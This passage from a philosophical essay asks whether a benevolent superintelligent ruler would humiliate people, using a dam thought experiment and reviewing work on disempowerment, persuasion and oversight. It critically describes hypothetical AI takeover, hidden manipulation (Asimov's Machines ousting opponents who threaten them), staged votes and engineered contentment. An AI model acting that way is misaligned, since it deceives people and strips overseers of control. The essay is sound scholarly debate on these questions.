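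In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence even without a ruler who excludes them, a coup or a law against taking part. They think that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting and going on strike, and because these systems need people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms need workers, who spend their wages as customers. This need is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

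AI could remove it. If AI systems do most work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human beings in charge will lose business to firms that don't, and countries will likewise fear falling behind their rivals. This can happen without anyone intending it. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. One system also can't easily compensate for another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to rely on the state for money even though it no longer depends on them.

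Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *absolute* disempowerment, in which people may be unable to meet even their basic needs, from *relative* disempowerment, in which they may be richer and safer than ever but no longer direct what happens. They compare relative disempowerment to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states. People might still vote, but the important decisions would no longer be connected to citizens or even to politicians. Relative disempowerment is much like life in the valley, except that nobody has overruled anyone.

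The prediction is controversial. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios and notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. A society in such upheaval might not be able to sustain that progress. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about even without direct control over AI systems. This is a useful reply to the view that people must supervise every machine, but it doesn't help the residents if one of the things they care about is making decisions about their valley.

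Other work makes the prediction more plausible. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI, and that these teams' work may already express human values poorly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI agent concerned with human welfare could cause the same loss of influence without any competition.

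If the loss did happen gradually, the argument from status would barely apply, because nobody would have marked anyone as inferior. The argument from voice would be harder to apply. Officials might listen to every complaint and sincerely wish they could act on it, which would show that a hearing is worth little when the listener can't change anything. The argument from control would apply most clearly. Kulveit and colleagues compare people with cattle, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". But nobody in their scenario need think of people as cattle, and on Margalit's account a humiliating condition must result from what people did or failed to do. This condition results from thousands of choices, each of which may have been reasonable. It seems unfortunate rather than humiliating until somebody notices what is happening, could restore people's influence, and refuses,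 because the condition then continues as a result of that refusal.

Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry that institutions that no longer need people will stop serving them, perhaps to the point of human extinction. This is an excellent reason to resist losing influence, but it has nothing to do with humiliation. The case of a benevolent ruler excludes this danger only by assuming that the ruler will keep serving people.

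### When exclusion is universal, kind and well founded

The argument from status fails if everyone is excluded, unless human beings can be second-class citizens in relation to the ruler itself. It would apply again as soon as the ruler gave a few people more influence than others. The ruler's kindness would not then answer the argument, because a society can be very kind to its second-class citizens.

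The argument from control still applies, but in a weaker form. It applies even if others have lost control too and the ruler uses its control well, because people don't control their vital interests when somebody else looks after them, however perfectly. But in a democracy people had only a small share in joint control of these decisions, and it is doubtful whether losing that share counts as losing *basic* control while they still choose their own work, friends and homes. The argument becomes stronger the more the ruler makes those choices too, and the less anyone can do to end its rule.

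The argument from voice holds up best, because a ruler can refuse everyone a hearing, do so kindly, and be right about every flood while still ignoring what people want their valley to be. But this argument applies only to a ruler that refuses to listen, and a ruler can listen to people without letting them decide. If the ruler answered the residents' objections and sometimes changed its plans because of them, they could not complain that it had denied them a voice. They could still complain about their lack of control if it made every final decision and nobody could ever take that power away.

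## Could any form of superintelligent rule avoid humiliation?

People could try to meet that complaint by limiting what the ruler may decide, or by keeping some way to dismiss it. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes twelve futures from Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, including several in which a superintelligence governs people. A "Benevolent Dictator" openly runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people in that scenario approve. A "Gatekeeper" interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone from creating another superintelligence. A "Protector God" hides, and intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control. Other arrangements could let people refuse the ruler's plans, take back its powers or move away.

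The complaints about contempt, pity, control, voice and permanent power suggest five tests for these arrangements. The ruler's conduct should show no contempt, and its help should not come from pity. People should keep basic control, meaning that they run their own lives and share in joint decisions that affect their vital interests. They should get a real hearing, in which the ruler must either answer their objections or change its plans. They should be able to withdraw its power in practice as well as on paper.

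| Arrangement | No contempt shown | No pity | Basic control kept | A real hearing | Power can be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Yes | Likely | Yes | Yes, since people decide | Yes, while people can manage without the advice |
| Intervention only to prevent catastrophe | Yes, if it gives reasons | Likely | Mostly | Only if it must answer objections | No |
| Matters reserved for human decision | Yes, if the matters are important | Depends | Within those matters | Within those matters | Only if people can redraw the boundary |
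| Human veto | Yes | Likely | Partly, since people can stop plans but not start them | Yes, since it needs their agreement | One plan at a time |
| Mandate that expires unless renewed | Yes | Depends | Mainly at renewal | Mainly before renewal | Yes, while people can manage without the ruler |
| Consultation without power | Yes, if it is sincere | Depends | No | Yes, if objections sometimes change plans | No |
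| Right to leave | Depends | Depends | Only for people with somewhere to go | No | Only for oneself |
| Hidden rule | No | Unlikely | No | No | No |

These verdicts assume a ruler that means well, but no arrangement can guarantee what the ruler feels. The verdicts on pity therefore reflect only how much opportunity each arrangement gives it to look down on people. The advice-only arrangement does best, mainly because a superintelligence that only advises doesn't rule. Every other arrangement fails a test or passes it only on some condition, but people could combine them. For example, they might let the ruler prevent catastrophes under a mandate that expires every ten years, and keep a list of matters that only human beings may decide.

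A right to leave is less useful than it sounds if the ruler governs the whole earth. The ruler could set aside a region that it did not govern, but like Tegmark's Gatekeeper it might still have to stop the people there from building a rival superintelligence. A mother whose son needs the ruler's medicine is also hardly free to go. The ruler could make the right more useful by sending medicine to the people who left.

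It is also unclear which matters people should reserve for themselves. They might start with whether to keep the ruler, what children learn and whether anyone may alter the human body. Anthropic, an AI developer, has written down a much more general limit. In January 2026 it published a constitution for its AI system Claude, which Lawfare describes as setting out high-level values to inform how the model responds. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026) reports that the constitution requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity. The constitution's first priority is that Claude should not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it.

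Anthropic wrote this for present systems, not for a ruler. A ruler that kept to it would not seize power, but a ban on disempowering humanity doesn't settle which decisions people must keep, since people who elect a powerless council still have votes. The humans best placed to correct Claude work for Anthropic, so a ruler built this way could leave the valley dependent on a company. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, object that the company's appeals to constitutionalism and virtue risk obscuring who has the power to shape AI behaviour and who answers for it. Anthropic says its central aim is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". Those qualities would be reassuring in a ruler, but a ruler that had them could still make every decision.

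### The dam under three arrangements

If the ruler may only **advise**, it tells the residents that the dam will collapse and shows them why. They vote for the dam anyway, and 300 people die. Nobody has humiliated the residents, but many have died, and the death toll grows with the number of such decisions. If 1,000 valleys faced the same choice and 95 percent of them took the advice, 50 dams would collapse and 15,000 people would die.

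Giving human beings the final decision also lets some of them decide for others, so not all of the dead chose the risk. Suppose the dam was approved by 60% to 40%, and 60 of the 300 dead were children. If the 240 adults voted in the same proportions as everyone else, 96 of them opposed the dam. Counting the children, 156 of the dead never agreed to it.

Under a **human veto**, the ruler cancels the dam unless the residents overturn the cancellation. If a simple majority can overturn it, the dam's 60 percent support is enough, and the same 300 people die. If overturning it takes two-thirds, the cancellation stands and everybody lives. The residents still make the final decision in the second case, but they need broader agreement to overrule a forecast. They might reasonably choose such a rule for themselves, as many countries do for constitutional changes.

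If the ruler may **intervene only to prevent catastrophe**, it cancels the dam, nobody dies, and the residents still decide most other things. But someone has to define catastrophe. With a threshold of 1,000 deaths, the ruler would have to let 300 people drown, while a threshold of one death would let it ban anything that occasionally kills someone, such as ladders. The people who live under this rule should set the threshold, because a ruler that set its own could take over any decision it liked.

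### Are 300 lives too high a price?

Many people would say that no amount of self-respect is worth 300 lives, and they have a strong case. The dead lose everything, including any chance of being respected. Most people would rather be humiliated than drown, and parents would certainly rather see their neighbours humiliated than see their children drown. It would be odd to tell a bereaved mother that the ruler let her daughter die to protect the majority's standing.

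The philosopher Seth Lazar accepts part of this view. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he grants that a good enough end could justify using power in otherwise objectionable ways. But he thinks the objections would leave a moral residue, and that the justification works only if nobody could achieve a comparable good by less objectionable means.

Both qualifications matter in the valley. The ruler can be right to override the residents and still humiliate them, and it then owes them something, such as an explanation and a share in deciding what to build instead. The requirement to use less objectionable means is also harder for a superintelligence to satisfy than for a government. A dam inspectorate may only be able to grant or refuse a permit, while the ruler could redesign the dam, find better rock a mile upstream or move the houses below it with their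 owners' agreement. The inspectorate therefore has a much better excuse than the ruler for overriding the residents because 300 people would otherwise die.

The argument that overriding people saves lives also has no obvious stopping point. A ruler could save somebody by overriding people's choices about what they eat, whether they ride motorcycles and whom they marry, and the same reasoning would justify taking over nearly all their decisions. It is more defensible to let the ruler override people only to save others who have not accepted the risk, as with the dam but not the fisherman. Under this limit, avoiding humiliation is not worth many deaths among people who never chose the danger, though it may be worth some among people who did.

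### Instructing something people cannot understand

Vetoes, reserved matters and mandates all depend on people understanding what they are deciding. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that it would be difficult to instruct even an obedient superintelligence sensibly, because it would probably have options that no human had ever imagined and that fit human concepts badly. Nobody can give a direct example of such an option, so Conitzer writes short memoirs for imaginary humans who serve ants and do what the ants would want in terms of the ants' own concepts.

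He is concerned with how to direct AI and doesn't discuss humiliation, but several of his memoirs resemble the arrangements for a superintelligent ruler. In one, the humans may only give the ants information. They tell the ants where food and predators are but can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the ants. In another, the humans may act, but only in ways that ants could recognize. They steer infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

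Reserved matters do somewhat better. In a third memoir, the ant hill is sacred, so the humans leave it alone and cover Mars with laboratories to protect the hill. The ants survive without learning what a planet is. Conitzer suggests that they might have liked to spread to other planets, even if it meant slightly modifying their ant hills. A list of reserved matters could limit people in the same way, because they would have to write it using the concepts they have now.

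If Conitzer is right, people with a veto would face a bad choice whenever the ruler proposed something they couldn't understand. If they approved it, the veto would be a formality, and if they rejected everything strange, they might die of the equivalent of the fungus.

The comparison with ants may be misleading, however. An ant has no concept of disease, but the residents understand what it means for a dam to collapse and kill 300 people. They can judge a proposal by its intended result, as patients judge surgery. Conitzer considers the possibility that superintelligence would not go far beyond human understanding, so that people could, with a lot of effort and help, contribute usefully to decisions. He doubts it, partly because physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. But people use and regulate devices that depend on quantum physics without that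 grasp. His worry is most serious if the ruler's aims, as well as its methods, become impossible to explain.

Lazar argues that people are owed reasons they can assess. In his view, a reasonably competent citizen must be able to tell whether those who govern have the authority to use their power and are using it legitimately. Citizens therefore need to know which rules and evidence led to a decision, whether similar cases are treated alike, and who authorized the power, but they don't need a detailed technical explanation. The residents could assess the ruler without understanding its hydrology, for instance by asking whether it would have cancelled the same dam if the upper villages had proposed it.

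Part of Lazar's reason is that people govern themselves less when they don't understand why they act as they do. He compares someone who follows an astrologer's advice and happens to prosper with someone who makes the same choices and knows why they are right. Residents who always followed the ruler's advice, and always prospered, would be like the astrologer's client unless they understood some of the ruler's reasons.

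One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. Most patients would prefer a treatment that works better for unknown reasons to a worse one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has trials to verify the results, trustworthy doctors and interests that doctors share with their patients, and that these are often missing when computers govern. A benevolent ruler might have all of them, since people could compare forty years of its flood forecasts with the floods. But they can't check its forecast about a dam it has cancelled, because a dam that nobody builds never collapses. (The ruler could let them build a copy in an empty valley and watch it fall.)

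### Consent and persuasion

A superintelligence could also make up an explanation that satisfied every reasonably competent citizen. Lazar requires justified understanding rather than a feeling of understanding, and people are not good at telling the two apart.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive current AI systems are. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In most of these, people rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation. AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. It moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 percent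 supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised giving by about 21 pence and canvassers by about 7.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies, since the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was. Accuracy mattered much less, and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. The participants were online volunteers who chatted with strangers, so other people may be harder to persuade, but a superintelligence would presumably be much more persuasive than these systems.

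Persuasion doesn't always spoil consent. If the ruler shows the residents a true forecast and they change their minds about the dam, they have responded sensibly. But the ruler might have been able to change their minds just as easily with a false forecast. If it could get the residents to agree to any proposal, their agreement would reflect what the ruler wanted, and we would learn very little from it about what they wanted. Present systems are far from being that persuasive, since about half of the opponents in the experiments remained unconvinced.

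The experiments suggest some precautions. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Its effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked people again five to ten months later. Before a vote on renewing its mandate, the ruler could therefore be required to argue slowly and briefly against human opponents, then keep silent on the subject for a year. These precautions would help less if people talked to the ruler every day about other things, and it might have methods of persuasion that no experiment has tested.

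People could instead vote on the mandate before anyone built the ruler. But they would know very little about what they were authorizing, and Lazar doubts that uninformed authorization is effective. If they voted after living with the ruler, they would know more, but they would find it harder to be sure that the decision was their own.

### Hidden rule

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), four Machines guide the world's economy, and officials regard them as tools. Small things start to go wrong, such as a delay to a canal in Mexico. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects that a group called the Society for Humanity is ignoring the Machines' instructions to discredit them, and he plans to ban it. Susan Calvin, a robot expert, tells him that the Machines are causing the failures themselves to ease the Society's members out of powerful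 positions. They do this because the Society threatens them and humanity needs them. One man loses his factory and gets another job where he can do no harm.

Disobeying a Machine achieves nothing, because it learns how far each executive tends to depart from its instructions and adjusts the instructions so that his disobedience produces the result it wanted. A ruler that could do this would make a human veto useless, since it could get the result it wanted by proposing something it knew people would reject. When Byerley asks a Machine about the errors, it answers only that the matter "admits of no explanation". Calvin guesses that the explanation would make people unhappy and hurt their pride.

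An official in the story similarly says that it is humiliating to have Europe's dependence on the richer North "advertised too blatantly". Discretion may well spare people this feeling, but the factory owner still seems to have good reason to feel humiliated. The Machines took away his factory because of his opinions and left him to think that he had run it badly. If they had dismissed him openly, he could at least have been angry with them instead of blaming himself.

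Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces, the climate and war. Her answer is unconvincing because the Machines, unlike a drought, choose whom to ruin.

Secrecy also prevents anyone from authorizing the ruler. Lazar imagines a town that deputizes 100 litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter, nobody can tell whether he has any authority, and Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him any. He also holds that people who can't tell whether they are being treated as equals don't have equal relations. On his account, hidden rule would therefore be worse than open rule.

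The philosophers Price and Vold imagine "ethical overlords" so skilful that people never notice the limits placed on them, and ask whether anyone wants to live in "a well-curated moral zoo". Price and Vold accept some limits, such as laws against slavery and child labour. But people can argue about those laws and repeal them, which they can't do with limits they have never noticed.

A ruler can act in secret without humiliating people. If it secretly strengthens the rock so that the valley residents' dam will stand, it makes their decision work. They might be embarrassed to learn of it later, but the ruler would have treated the choice as theirs. If it instead delays their cement until they lose interest in the dam, it defeats their decision and lets them think they changed their minds. So a hidden protector could avoid humiliating people only if it did nothing except help their plans succeed,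 and it couldn't help every plan succeed.

### Staged participation

A ruler could instead govern openly and let people decide only things that cannot matter. The residents might elect a council and debate the name of the reservoir. In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Sorota, who works on democratic innovation, fears that citizens could become spectators whose ballots "merely reshuffle the supervisory committee overseeing an automated empire". Byerley is in a similar position. He holds the highest office on earth, but Calvin predicts that he would find it impossible to ban the Society.

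Small powers aren't humiliating if everybody knows they are small. Parish councillors, for example, look after benches and footpaths, and doing so doesn't make them fools. Staging also requires deception about the stakes. A toddler with a toy steering wheel may believe that she is driving the car, and her parents don't wrong her by letting her believe it. But if a company let its chief executive believe he was running it when he wasn't, he would have an excellent reason to feel humiliated from his first day, even before he found out.

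It is not always clear which decisions matter, though. Suppose the ruler finds six dam sites that are equally safe and productive, and lets the residents choose between them. The choice affects nothing the ruler measures, but it determines whose fields are flooded and which view disappears. This is real participation, because the residents care about these things and the ruler has no better answer. A ruler that wanted people to decide some important matters could look for more choices like this.

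If people had never chosen anything the ruler thought was worse, that would be one sign that their participation was staged. If the residents have voted for fifty years and every result has matched the ruler's preference, either they agree with it remarkably often or their votes do nothing. To show that the votes count, the ruler would sometimes have to let them build at the prettier site and have less electricity. Real participation will sometimes lead to worse results, and people can accept losing electricity much more easily than losing lives, so it makes sense to start with decisions like this one.

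Participation can also become empty without anyone intending it. Sorota describes officials who start by consulting an algorithm and end up rarely overriding it, partly because their institution discourages doing so and partly because they have forgotten how. The same could happen to residents whose ruler may only advise them. Sorota prefers systems that help people deliberate, such as Taiwan's vTaiwan platform, which uses machine learning to find where thousands of public comments agree and disagree but doesn't recommend policies. He also writes that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed", which is a fair criticism of consulting people without giving them power.

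### Engineered contentment

Finally, the ruler could use drugs, schools or years of friendly conversation to change people until they no longer minded its rule. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) describes three ways to exercise power over people, which are affecting how well their lives go, changing their options, and influencing their beliefs and desires. On his account, a ruler that made the residents stop wanting a dam would exercise power over them just as it would by cancelling the dam.

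Changing people's feelings would leave their original reason for complaint in place and give them another, because the ruler would be treating their objection as a symptom. The residents said that they had the right to decide about the river, and the ruler responded by putting something in the water to change how they felt.

The case is different if somebody asks for the change. A resident who has been bitter about the dam for twenty years might want a pill to end the bitterness, and it would be unkind to refuse her. People take painkillers for a broken leg without thinking the pills mend the bone. If she knows what her pill does and can stop taking it, she is managing her own feelings, and the ruler humiliates her no more than a pharmacist would.

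But if nearly everyone took the pill, the other safeguards would stop working. Hardly anyone would use the veto or speak at a hearing, and the ruler's mandate would pass almost unanimously every ten years. The ruler would also lose a way to discover its mistakes, since it learns from people's complaints what they want their valley to be. Engineered contentment would thus make an arrangement appear to pass every test when people could no longer use its safeguards.

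One could try to rule this out by asking people beforehand whether they accept the change. If they would have refused, their later approval shouldn't count, because the change produced it. This works for adults but not for children, who don't yet have settled views. Every society shapes its children's wishes, and most hope the children will grow up to like living there. For their agreement to mean anything, the ruler would have to raise them to be capable of refusing, and teach them enough hydrology and history to argue with it about dams. Some would then refuse, and if they had the final say, they would sometimes be wrong.
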